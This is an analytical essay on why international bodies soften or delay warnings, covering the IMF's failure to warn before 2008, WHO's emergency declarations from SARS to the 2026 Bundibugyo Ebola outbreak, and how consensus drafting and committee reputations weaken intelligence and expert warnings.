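The IMF created a version for advanced economies in 2009. When staff applied it to data that had been available in 2006, it rated Iceland, Britain and the United States as highly likely to suffer a crisis the following year. This is limited evidence, because the designers already knew which countries had got into trouble and could choose their measures accordingly. An exercise designed in 2004 might have focused on the dollar and missed the problems in the banks.

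Leaving these countries out was not strictly softening, because there was no assessment to weaken. But if embarrassment was the reason, it affected the process earlier than softening would have, because without a test staff did not have to decide what to do with an awkward result.

The United States also refused the voluntary examination of its financial sector, despite repeated IMF requests from 2004 to 2007. It later agreed to one, and the IMF published the *United States Financial System Stability Assessment* in 2010. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, argued in a VoxEU column that the refusal showed how little leverage the IMF had over its largest member.

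An earlier examination may not have raised the alarm. The IMF examined Britain and Ireland in 2006 and reassured both. When IMF staff reviewed the whole programme in 2009, they doubted that the usual methods would have caught the subprime problem. They also thought that some teams had lacked candour because they wanted to avoid conflict with national officials. The teams had tested banks against fairly mild shocks, partly because governments were sensitive about considering worse ones.

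A fairer comparison is between countries that had similar problems and went through the same kind of review. The evaluation provides several:

| Country | Dangers that staff raised | Reassurance they gave |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Banks' reliance on market borrowing; a fall in house prices, as a threat to consumer spending | One of the strongest banking systems among advanced economies |
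| Ireland | Banks' exposure to an overheated property market | A positive outlook for the financial system |
| Spain | Rapid credit growth and a possible housing downturn | A soft landing, with banks able to absorb large shocks |
| Switzerland | Heavy borrowing and foreign exposure at the two largest banks | Little concern about the system as a whole in the 2007 country report |

The same unit in the IMF's European department covered Britain and Ireland. Its staff supported Irish plans to tighten the rules on large mortgages but apparently did not raise the idea with the British, whose risks were similar. This fits the charge that the IMF went easier on powerful members. Yet the IMF also warned Switzerland, a major financial centre, about its biggest banks. Wagner suggests that the staff had long paid attention to Swiss finance because it was such a large part of the economy, and that Swiss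 officials seemed more interested in the IMF's views. A government's attitude to criticism may therefore matter as well as its voting power.

### People who did warn

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave one of the clearest warnings in August 2005. Speaking in a personal capacity at the US Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, he argued that financial innovation could make the world more fragile, even though it let investors share risks. The way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks, and low interest rates made this worse. If confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another. Rajan asked supervisors to be more vigilant and policymakers to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn".

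The IMF put Rajan's speech on its website, and he repeated the argument elsewhere, but the speech had no influence on the IMF's work programme or on the global reports that followed. The explanation Lamdany and colleagues heard most often was that staff thought the danger improbable. Some interviewees blamed a turf dispute, saying that Rajan's colleagues objected to the chief economist taking the lead on financial questions, which belonged to another department.

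Rajan had described the danger as improbable but very costly, so its low probability was a poor reason to ignore it. With the costs used earlier in the dam example, a 5% chance would be enough to justify a warning. The staff would have had a better reason if they thought the chance was far lower or the damage would be small. They gave no probabilities, so we cannot tell whether they had such a reason.

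William White and Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel organization owned by central banks, had been making a related argument for several years. They argued that low inflation did not guarantee stability, because credit and asset prices could rise dangerously while consumer prices stayed steady, and that central banks should therefore take account of credit booms when setting interest rates. Borio and Philip Lowe published a paper on this in 2002, and Borio and White presented another at Jackson Hole in 2003.

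Borio and White criticized the policies of the central banks that owned their employer, so powerful owners do not always keep staff quiet. Their task was easier than an IMF country team's in one respect, because they were making a general case about monetary policy and did not have to discuss the wording of a report with a particular finance ministry.

National officials later named White and the economist Nouriel Roubini among the few outsiders who had expressed grave concern. The IMF rarely referred to such outside work. Lamdany and colleagues attributed this to insularity, since IMF economists probably knew about the work. But these people are easier to identify in hindsight, because in 2005 an IMF economist would also have been reading many equally qualified people who thought the financial system had become safer.

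### Groupthink and deference

Lamdany and colleagues gave most weight to groupthink, intellectual capture and weak internal governance. They concluded that political constraints were not a major factor, "with the possible exception of self-censorship", but acknowledged that their ranking was subjective.

Most IMF staff were macroeconomists with similar training. They generally believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble. Many also thought finance had little effect on the wider economy, and their standard models represented finance only crudely.

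IMF staff also sometimes misread the data they had. For example, they took comfort in households owning more than they owed. A family with a $300,000 house and a $240,000 mortgage has $60,000 in equity, but if the price of the house falls by a quarter, the family owes $15,000 more than the house is worth. Some IMF reviewers pointed out this weakness in the reasoning at the time.

Intellectual capture means that a monitor defers to the expertise and outlook of those it monitors. The US Federal Reserve and other large central banks had more economists than the IMF's country teams and better access to information about individual banks. IMF staff felt uncomfortable challenging these central banks and were sometimes in awe of them. Ten outside advisers, including White, reviewed the evaluation's preliminary findings. In their summary (Independent Evaluation Office 2010), they said the convergence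 of views between the IMF and the large advanced countries looked like "complete intellectual capture".

Deference also affected how much evidence the staff demanded. Banerji found that they needed more proof to criticize an advanced economy than an emerging one. They praised securitization for spreading risk even though they didn't know who held it, but hesitated to warn of dangers without detailed data.

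Poor organization made these errors harder to correct. Departments did not share information, and reviewers from other departments usually saw reports too late to change much. In one survey, almost half of respondents from departments that deal with individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. A risk could therefore appear in that report without reaching the team that reviewed the United States.

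IMF staff accepted that they had failed to warn but disputed parts of this diagnosis. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and said they had considered contrary opinions but wrongly judged the much larger body of mainstream evidence to be stronger. They also pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too, so hiring a more varied staff would not necessarily have helped.

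The staff also said that they had lacked information on banks' off-balance-sheet risks and that supervisors had resisted sharing it. Lamdany and colleagues replied that plenty of relevant data had been available and that the staff had ignored or misread it. They noted that the $1 trillion loss estimate of April 2008 had required no new access to data. This is a good argument against missing data as the main cause, though by then the staff could tell from events which risks to examine.

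### Self-censorship and pressure

Staff also told the evaluators they had been afraid to disagree. Several senior people thought strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. The models of cautious officials assume these same incentives. Many staff expected management to side with a large country's government in any dispute. One former senior official said that candid surveillance of the largest shareholders did not exist, because "you're owned by these governments".

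In October 2009 one of the IMF departments that deal with individual countries surveyed its staff about what had gone wrong. One respondent complained that it had "no courage to take on countries, especially G7", the group of seven large rich democracies. Just under half of the economists agreed that their managers listened to their ideas.

According to Banerji, early drafts of the global reports became milder on country issues as they passed through review. Country departments, senior staff and management were sensitive to how large shareholder governments would read the text. This is the evaluation's most direct evidence of softening, because it shows both a change in the text and a motive for it. It does not establish that reviewers removed a clear warning about US mortgages or bank debt, so it is hard to know how much the changes mattered in this crisis.

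One member of management explained the reluctance to confront the United States as a matter of priorities, saying there was little point in opposing the Federal Reserve or the Treasury "if you cannot impact the outcome" and that doing so would have taken up scarce staff time. The first reason resembles the legitimate reason for silence discussed earlier, that an official who expects to be ignored gains less by warning. But the IMF had 186 other members, many of whose banks and exporters depended on the United States, and they could have acted on a warning even if Washington did not.

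Staff and management reported no overt pressure from the United States to change the message of its country review. But staff said officials in some other large advanced economies, which the evaluators did not name, had explicitly pressed them to tone down criticism. A person who worked on one large country said the final meetings "were really just negotiation sessions on language". Governments sometimes asked the IMF to replace members of a team, and Wagner writes that some mission chiefs had reportedly lost their assignments this way. There were few such cases, but staff throughout the institution knew about them.

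The evaluation's sources disagree about political pressure on the IMF's global reports. Banerji found no evidence of direct political pressure on the parts relevant to the crisis. The outside advisers to the Independent Evaluation Office said that major countries had pressed the IMF over the messages in its global surveillance, and that this could have contributed to self-censorship. Both could be right if the pressure concerned other subjects, such as exchange rates.

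At least once, the pressure was for more scrutiny rather than less. Some US supervisors reportedly encouraged the *Global Financial Stability Report* team to look more closely at the complex investments that later caused heavy losses, but the IMF's own country department did not support the idea. The Board, which represents governments, also often criticized the global reports as too optimistic.

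Management denied that politics had shaped the message. "We missed what we missed because we missed it," one member told Banerji. In an IMF (2011) press release, the managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, thanked the evaluators for their constructive ideas. In his statement to the Board, he called the failure to warn a "humbling fact".

None of these witnesses was neutral, and most of them spoke after the crash. Employees who had stayed silent might prefer to blame fear, and managers who had ignored dissent might prefer to claim that nobody saw the danger. The documents from before the crisis are more reliable, and the private optimism in them suggests that sincere error was the main cause up to mid-2007. Self-censorship probably made the error last longer, because the few people with doubts had reasons not to press them. The documents cannot show how many such people there were.

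Governments may also have influenced the IMF by deciding what it worked on. In the VoxEU column, Bossone argued that the United States wanted the IMF to concentrate on exchange rates and trade imbalances, and that the IMF did so. In June 2007 the Board adopted new surveillance rules, which many staff understood as an instruction to judge whether currencies were wrongly valued. A dispute over how to apply the rules to China prevented the IMF from completing its 2007 review of that country. Large shareholders also pressed for job cuts, which absorbed managers' attention as the crisis unfolded. All this left less time to develop warnings about banks, without requiring anyone to weaken one.

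### Evidence from IMF forecasts

The IMF's economic forecasts provide a larger sample for testing whether it routinely favours powerful countries or their friends, which interviews about one crisis cannot show. In *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (2008), Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland compared forecasts with outcomes for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. They used votes in the United Nations General Assembly to measure how closely each country aligned with the United States.

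The IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States more often, and for countries that owed it more money relative to the size of their economies. Dreher and colleagues called the second pattern defensive forecasting, because an optimistic forecast makes the IMF's own lending look sounder. In a 2014 study of IMF forecasts, the Independent Evaluation Office found no general bias in most lending programmes, but the first forecasts for countries with exceptionally large loans tended to be too optimistic. Staff usually corrected these at the programme's first review.

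These studies make political influence on the IMF's figures more plausible, but they are limited evidence about warnings. Countries that vote with the United States may differ from others in ways that make their inflation harder to predict. A low inflation forecast is also quite different from a failure to warn of a banking crisis.

Researchers may also be unable to tell from forecasts whether staff are hiding a tail risk, a small chance of a very harmful event. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of a crisis in which its economy would shrink by 3%, and will otherwise grow by 3%. Its average expected growth is 1.8%. If staff forecast this average but falsely put the chance of a crisis at 5%, their forecast rises to 2.7%, and a researcher with enough data might detect the bias. But if staff forecast only the most likely outcome, they will write 3% whether or not they are honest about the risk,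 and their forecasts will be too high on average either way.

The voting measure is also least useful for studying the United States, the country that mattered most before 2008. Researchers can use it to test whether the IMF favours governments that side with the United States, but the United States cannot be more or less aligned with itself. To find out whether the IMF went easy on its largest shareholder, they still have to rely on the drafts and on comparisons like the one between Britain and Ireland.

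## The World Health Organization and pandemic alerts

Governments also control the World Health Organization (WHO). Its member states elect its Director-General, fund its work and meet each year in the World Health Assembly to set its policy. IMF economists could study American mortgages in published data, but WHO often depends on the government of the country where an outbreak began for information about its severity. WHO's main alarm is the formal declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. Because the declaration is a single act on a specific date, softening it usually means delaying it.

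### SARS and the 2003 travel warnings

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, began in southern China in November 2002. International rules then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the outbreak, and for months Chinese officials released little information. WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. On 2 April it advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, and on 23 April it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. It did this without the consent of the governments concerned. The Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said publicly that WHO could have helped more if China had let it in earlier.

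Canadian officials protested and lobbied hard against the advice about Toronto, and WHO withdrew it within a week. WHO said the city's outbreak had eased, so it is difficult to tell how much the pressure mattered.

Brundtland was in a strong position to offend governments because she was a former prime minister of Norway and had already announced that she would not seek a second term as director-general. SARS had also reached Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, where doctors could tell WHO much of what China had not. The disease killed 774 people before health workers stopped its spread that July.

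### How WHO declares an emergency

The Assembly responded by rewriting the rules as WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which took effect in 2007, are legally binding, and apply to any disease, including unknown ones. Governments must assess unusual events on their territory and, within 24 hours of that assessment, tell WHO about any that might become an international emergency. They must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. They must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. A government's strongest motive for hiding an outbreak, the prospect of trade restrictions, is therefore also one of the criteria for reporting it.

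The Regulations define an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether an event meets this definition, after consulting the affected government. If the two agree that it does, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises whether there is an emergency.

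The Director-General chooses the emergency committee's members, who include an expert nominated by the affected government. That government can also present its case, but it cannot ask the committee to postpone a meeting. The committee only advises. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency even though nine committee members opposed the declaration and six supported it.

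A declaration is useful because it draws attention, money and staff to an outbreak. The recommendations that come with it are not binding on any country.

The Regulations require the Director-General to consider the scientific evidence, the risk to health, and the risks of international spread and of interference with travel and trade. They also say that WHO's measures should avoid disrupting trade unnecessarily. But the definition of an emergency concerns the outbreak itself, not whether an announcement would help. WHO officials nevertheless gave that question great weight in 2014.

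### What the affected government controls

WHO can use reports from doctors, journalists or other countries, but it must try to verify them with the government concerned before acting on them. It can offer to send experts but cannot insist. It also cannot tell other countries most of what a government reports until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, found evidence that the government cannot contain the disease, or met one of a few other conditions. Even then, it must consult that government before releasing the information.

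A government that dislikes WHO's message can reply slowly, count cases narrowly or keep investigators out. It does not need to threaten anyone, because WHO's staff know they will need its help later.

This raises the threshold for issuing a warning. If a false alarm does 5 units of harm and a missed alarm does 100, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a real threat exceeds 4.8%. Suppose that any declaration, right or wrong, also does 20 units of harm by reducing cooperation. WHO then minimizes expected harm by declaring only when the probability exceeds (5 + 20)/(5 + 100), or about 24%. The resulting delay might be reasonable if the loss of cooperation is real. But the affected government can make WHO expect a larger loss, and so raise the threshold, by appearing easily offended.

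Having only one level of alarm makes matters worse. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 10 if WHO stays silent and 24.5 if it makes a declaration, so it would wait. If it could also issue a milder alert that caused a loss of only 2 and prevented half the damage, the expected loss would be 7, and WHO would do best to issue that alert at once.

WHO has milder ways to communicate, including risk assessments and internal grades that determine how many staff it sends. These attract less attention, so they are easier to use but less effective as warnings to other countries.

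### Influenza in 2009

The first emergency under the new rules brought the opposite complaint. Swine flu, a new strain of influenza, appeared in Mexico and the United States, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 25 April 2009. On 11 June, she declared it a pandemic under a separate system of influenza alerts. By then WHO knew of nearly 30,000 cases, most of them mild, in 74 countries.

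Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO announced a pandemic, and many ended up with vaccine they did not need. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of causing unjustified fear. Critics also pointed out that some WHO advisers had links to drug companies and that WHO had kept the Emergency Committee's membership secret.

An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg published its review of WHO's handling of the pandemic in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticized the secrecy and WHO's inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic. WHO's alert levels measured how far the virus had spread, but much of the public took "pandemic" to mean that it was very deadly.

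Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers later estimated the true first-year toll at about 150,000 to 575,000. That is similar to an ordinary influenza season, though more of the victims were young. WHO was right about the spread of the virus, and in April nobody could be sure how deadly it would be.

Some of the political pressure was against raising the alert. At the Assembly in May, several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, had urged Chan not to announce a pandemic on the basis of spread alone.

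### Ebola in 2014

On 23 March 2014, WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in the West African country of Guinea. The virus can kill most of the people it infects. The next day, officials recommended raising the outbreak to the second of WHO's three internal emergency grades, which would bring more staff without alarming Guinea's trading partners.

The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and memos from the following months, which CBS News describes in *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. A memo of 25 March said that health workers were dying and that neighbouring Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported suspected infections. In mid-April, after at least 100 deaths, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders in an email with the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Stella Chungong, another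 WHO official, called for a drastic change of course.

WHO's public message was calmer. In early April its spokesman, Gregory Hartl, told reporters that the outbreak "isn't different from previous outbreaks". WHO also contradicted warnings from Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity working in Guinea, that the disease was getting out of control.

Some of this optimism was probably sincere. The roughly two dozen earlier Ebola outbreaks had together infected about 2,200 people, and responders had contained them with fairly basic methods. Pierre Rollin, a specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), returned from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked.

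Guinea's health ministry also made the epidemic look smaller by sharing figures only for confirmed cases and deaths, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Pierre Formenty, a WHO Ebola expert, wrote in a trip report that the aim was to reassure foreigners working in the mining industry. In June, WHO sent Sylvie Briand, head of its epidemic diseases department, to persuade the government to be more open. Guinean officials objected when WHO published figures that differed from theirs. A government spokesman later denied that Guinea had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

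Sincere optimism is a weaker explanation for what happened in June. By then, the outbreak was larger than any before it, surpassing the one that infected 425 people in Uganda in 2000. On 4 June, Lucien Manga of WHO told Briand that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the disease and might harm the countries involved, and that diplomacy might work better. On 10 June, Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others told Chan in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

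The CDC activated its own emergency centre on 9 July. Later that month, a sick passenger carried the virus from Liberia to Nigeria. On 30 July, Joanne Liu, the president of Doctors Without Borders, urged Chan to act. By the time Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after WHO had announced the outbreak, nearly 1,000 people had died.

### WHO's defence

WHO denied that it had delayed for political reasons. In a report carried by CTV News, its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that critics had misread the leaked documents. WHO argued in internal talking points that people crossed the borders between the three affected countries so freely that spread among them did not show a wider danger. On this view, the case in Nigeria was the first sign of a wider danger.

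Christopher Stokes of Doctors Without Borders found it very strange not to consider an epidemic in three countries international. The Regulations make no exception for porous borders. The June memo had also warned of spread to three more countries, but they all border Guinea, so WHO might have made the same argument about them.

WHO's better argument was that declaring an emergency would have done harm. Bruce Aylward, who led its Ebola response, said that governments had reacted to the alarm by restricting travel instead of sending people and money. Briand compared a declaration to signing a "death warrant" for a developing country's economy. Restrictions can also keep out doctors and supplies. But neighbouring countries restricted travel that summer as the epidemic worsened, so avoiding the word "emergency" gave only limited protection.

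WHO was also short of money and staff. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about 20% in 2013, and it was also dealing with polio and the MERS virus. These problems explain the slow response in Guinea better than they explain the late declaration, since a declaration was a way to ask others for help. WHO had declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, so it had not stopped declaring emergencies after the criticism of 2009.

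The memo of 10 June is stronger evidence of softening than anything in the IMF's files on 2008. It describes the danger, then advises against even discussing an alarm because the affected governments would resent it. Its writers may have wanted to keep those governments' cooperation for the sake of public health, as well as to avoid a quarrel, but either way they recommended withholding a warning because it was unwelcome.

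Career incentives may also have mattered. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who served on the Ebola Emergency Committee, said that WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. That would give officials a reason to avoid conflict even if WHO headquarters never asked them to.

### COVID-19 in January 2020

China's size and importance made it harder for WHO to confront than Guinea. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Its staff asked China for details and in the following weeks complained privately about how little they received.

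The Associated Press obtained recordings of these internal meetings and reported on them in June 2020. Michael Ryan, who led WHO's emergency work, compared the situation to SARS, when WHO had kept asking China for updates. Gauden Galea, its representative in Beijing, said that China was giving WHO information fifteen minutes before state television broadcast it. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, but the authorities withheld it for more than a week.

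After meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January 2020, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus publicly praised China's openness, and two days later he said that the country was setting a new standard for outbreak response. WHO needed China's permission to send in a team of international experts, which arrived in February. The praise may have helped to secure that permission, but it also gave other governments less reason to suspect that the Chinese figures were incomplete.

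The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. Chinese officials had confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and several other countries had found cases among travellers. The committee was still split almost equally over whether to declare an emergency. Some members thought it was too early to use a designation they called "restrictive and binary" when there were few cases abroad. The committee suggested that WHO consider creating an intermediate level of alert. On 23 January, the day China sealed off Wuhan, Tedros said that this was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. WHO then knew of 584 cases and 17 deaths.

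Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January, on the committee's advice. By then there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases, 98 of them outside China, and the virus had spread between people in four other countries.

The evidence of softening is mixed. WHO praised China in public while expressing frustration in private, and its need for access gave it a motive to soften its alarms. But Tedros could point to experts who honestly disagreed about whether to declare an emergency, and the delay after their first meeting was only eight days. China may have had more influence earlier, by withholding data WHO needed to make an assessment rather than by getting WHO to soften one.

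The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also thought the Regulations made WHO too cautious, and recommended letting WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The panel also proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General, who would then not need to seek votes for re-election.

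### What an earlier declaration could have changed

If infections double every four days, a government that acts eight days earlier faces a quarter as many. An earlier declaration could therefore have made a large difference if governments had acted on it.

Most governments did little after WHO declared the emergency on 30 January 2020. The independent panel called February a lost month, in which too many countries waited to see what would happen. Many took strong measures only in March, around the time Tedros began describing the outbreak as a pandemic. That word then had no legal force under the Regulations, and WHO had already issued its highest alarm. If governments were waiting for hospitals in Italy to fill up, declaring the emergency on 22 January would probably have made very little difference.

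Some governments did respond quickly, but with travel bans that WHO had advised against. The United States announced restrictions on travellers from China the day after the declaration. A more candid account of the gaps in China's data might have changed governments' plans more than an earlier declaration would have.

The argument that delay led to deaths is stronger for the Ebola epidemic, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Two months passed between the June memo and the declaration, and outside help could have built treatment centres in that time. About a month after the declaration, the UN Security Council backed a special Ebola mission, which encouraged countries to send supplies and health workers, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The United States promised up to 3,000 troops. But the declaration was not the only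 reason for this help, because the case in Nigeria and the infection of two American aid workers in July had also frightened governments. It is uncertain whether an alarm in June would have brought the same response.

### The amended rules

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set 19 September 2025 as the date the changes would take effect for most countries. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

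The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an infectious disease must have spread widely across several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these things. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. Because the criteria include high risk, WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before the damage occurs.

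The new level sits above the ordinary emergency, so it does not provide the milder alert that the COVID-19 committee had suggested. An official worried about offending a government must still start by declaring an ordinary emergency. That may now seem less drastic because a more serious level exists, but governments may also take it as a sign that they can wait.

Other changes affect WHO's access to information and its openness:

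| Subject | 2005 rules | Amended rules |
|---|---|---|
| A government refuses WHO's help with a serious risk | WHO "may" share what it knows with other countries | WHO "should" share it |
| A government lacks the information to judge an event | It "may" keep WHO informed | It "should" do so |
| The Director-General announces a decision | Countries receive the committee's views | They also receive its membership and the supporting evidence |

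"Should" is stronger than "may", but WHO and governments can still refuse. The amendments did not give WHO a right to enter a country, and they left the confidentiality rules largely unchanged.

### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared the first emergency under the amended rules in response to another Ebola epidemic. The outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, in the previous two days.

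WHO admitted that it did not know the true number of infections. But it concluded that the outbreak was probably much larger than the official count, because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of unexplained deaths had appeared across Ituri. WHO treated poor information as a reason to act, whereas in 2014 Guinea's incomplete figures had made the epidemic look less urgent.

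Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). "I did not do this lightly," he told member states, according to EMJ's *79th WHA*. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both his declaration and his judgement that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

Tedros could have done this without the amendments, because the 2005 text already let a Director-General declare an emergency with the affected government's agreement and consult the committee afterwards. Chan could have tried the same in 2014. The governments were also unusually cooperative. WHO thanked both for their frankness about the danger, and Uganda postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people. The case shows that WHO can raise an alarm quickly when the affected governments agree, but not what it would do under the amended rules if one refused.

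An early alarm was not enough to stop the epidemic. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported in late August that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. But WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, about twice as many as in late August. Fighting kept health workers out of some areas, and the virus had been spreading for some time before anyone detected it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), the legal researcher Reza Khabook also blames cuts in American aid, which ended the work of thousands of community health workers who might have spotted the disease sooner.

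The travel bans that WHO officials had feared in 2014 also followed. Within days, the United States barred travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although WHO had listed no cases in South Sudan when it declared the emergency. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup.

WHO had told countries not to close their borders, saying such measures "have no basis in science". That goes further than the research Khabook describes, which finds that travel restrictions can delay a disease's spread for a while but not prevent it. A short delay may help a country that uses it to prepare. But Khabook argues that blanket bans also discourage governments from reporting outbreaks openly. The next government to find a dangerous virus will know that Uganda reported its cases promptly and that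 its citizens lost access to the United States within days.

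## What drafting by consensus does to a warning

Many official warnings are drafted by consensus, which means they are issued only when all the participants, or all those with a veto, accept the wording. US intelligence agencies go through an estimate together line by line, and governments do the same with the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports. WHO's Director-General, by contrast, can declare an emergency alone, even against the advice of most of the emergency committee. Consensus drafting can weaken a warning even if none of the participants wants to hide anything.

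### Combining three judgements

Suppose three intelligence agencies are estimating the probability that a country will invade its neighbour. All three start at 50%. Each then collects evidence independently, and they arrive at 60%, 70% and 80%. They could average their figures and report 70%. If each has a veto over the wording, they can report no more than the least alarmed agency will accept, which is 60%. Or they could report the figure that a majority accepts, 70%, with a note naming the agencies that preferred 60% and 80%.

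All these figures are too low. Each agency has separate evidence of an invasion, so together they have a stronger case than any of them has alone. Because the agencies started from even odds and their evidence is independent, they can combine it by converting their probabilities into odds and multiplying them. Probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1, 2.33 to 1 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 14 to 1, or 93%. A reader can do this calculation with the named dissents, but not with "60%" alone.

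The gap shrinks if the agencies' evidence overlaps. Suppose all three have the same intercepted message, which alone would raise the probability to 60%, and the least alarmed agency has nothing else. Multiplying their odds would count the message three times. Counting it once gives odds of 6.2 to 1, or 86%. If the most alarmed agency has already seen everything the others have, the answer is 80%. If all three have identical evidence but read it differently, there is no separate evidence to combine, and the average of 70% is reasonable.

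When a danger is rare, the way agencies combine their estimates can determine whether they issue a warning at all. Suppose the agencies start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence that triples the odds. Each now puts the danger at 2.9%, so they would report 2.9% whether they averaged their estimates or gave each agency a veto. That is below the 4.8% threshold from the dam example. But combining their evidence raises the probability to 21%, so the agencies should issue a warning even though none of them has enough evidence to justify one alone.

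The most alarmed agency also has a veto, and could in principle refuse to sign a report that puts the danger at only 60%. But if the agencies cannot agree, no warning goes out, and the least alarmed agency has the least objection to that outcome.

### Why committees hide disagreement

Visser and Swank (2007) explain in *On Committees of Experts* why committees often don't name dissenters, even if doing so preserves more information. In their model, committee members share their evidence and then vote on a step that would be unwise without good evidence for it, such as issuing a public warning. As in Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputation, incompetent members see only noise, but here competent ones always see the truth. Outsiders never learn whether the decision was right, so they judge the members by whether the committee seems to agree.

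Suppose each member of a two-person committee has a 50% chance of being competent. That chance falls to 33% for each member if outsiders learn that the two disagreed, and rises to 60% if they learn that the two agreed. Even a member who lost the argument therefore looks more competent if the committee appears to agree.

In this model, committees can warn too much as well as too little. If a warning needs both votes, issuing one suggests that the members agreed, so outsiders raise their estimate of each member's chance of being competent to 60%. Silence might mean that the members disagreed, so outsiders lower that estimate to 45%. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes issue a warning even when their evidence conflicts. If everyone expected a warning, the bias is toward silence instead.

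Visser and Swank's assumption that nobody learns the truth fits a warning about a distant danger better than one about next month's war. They note that some people gain by dissenting, such as an academic who wants to look independent or a delegate who must show loyalty to a department. But open dissent can be rare even where the rules allow it. The 2005 version of their paper cites a finding that only 8% of votes on policy directives in the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

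Making a committee publish its discussions may not help much. Swank and Visser (2008) argue in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* that members will respond by settling their differences privately beforehand. Their case study of the Federal Reserve offers suggestive evidence.

### Words that everyone can accept

A committee can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

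Kent then asked the other board members what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, though they had all approved the same sentence. The attack never came, but the wording could have mattered. A probability of 20% would justify minor precautions, while a major step such as moving troops might make sense only above 50%.

Kent proposed giving a few words fixed ranges of probability, and banning phrases such as "serious possibility" altogether. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and he gave up on an official vocabulary. David Wark later surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. His results, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, show that Kent was right about which words caused trouble:

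| Expression | Kent's proposed meaning | Main range of answers in Wark's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 75–99% |
| Probable, probably | 63–87% | 50–90% |
| Possible, possibly | Likelihood that nobody can estimate | 10–80% |
| Serious possibility | Banned | 25–95% |

Policy officials also tended to assign the same words lower probabilities than the analysts did, so a warning could lose some of its force even if its wording stayed the same.

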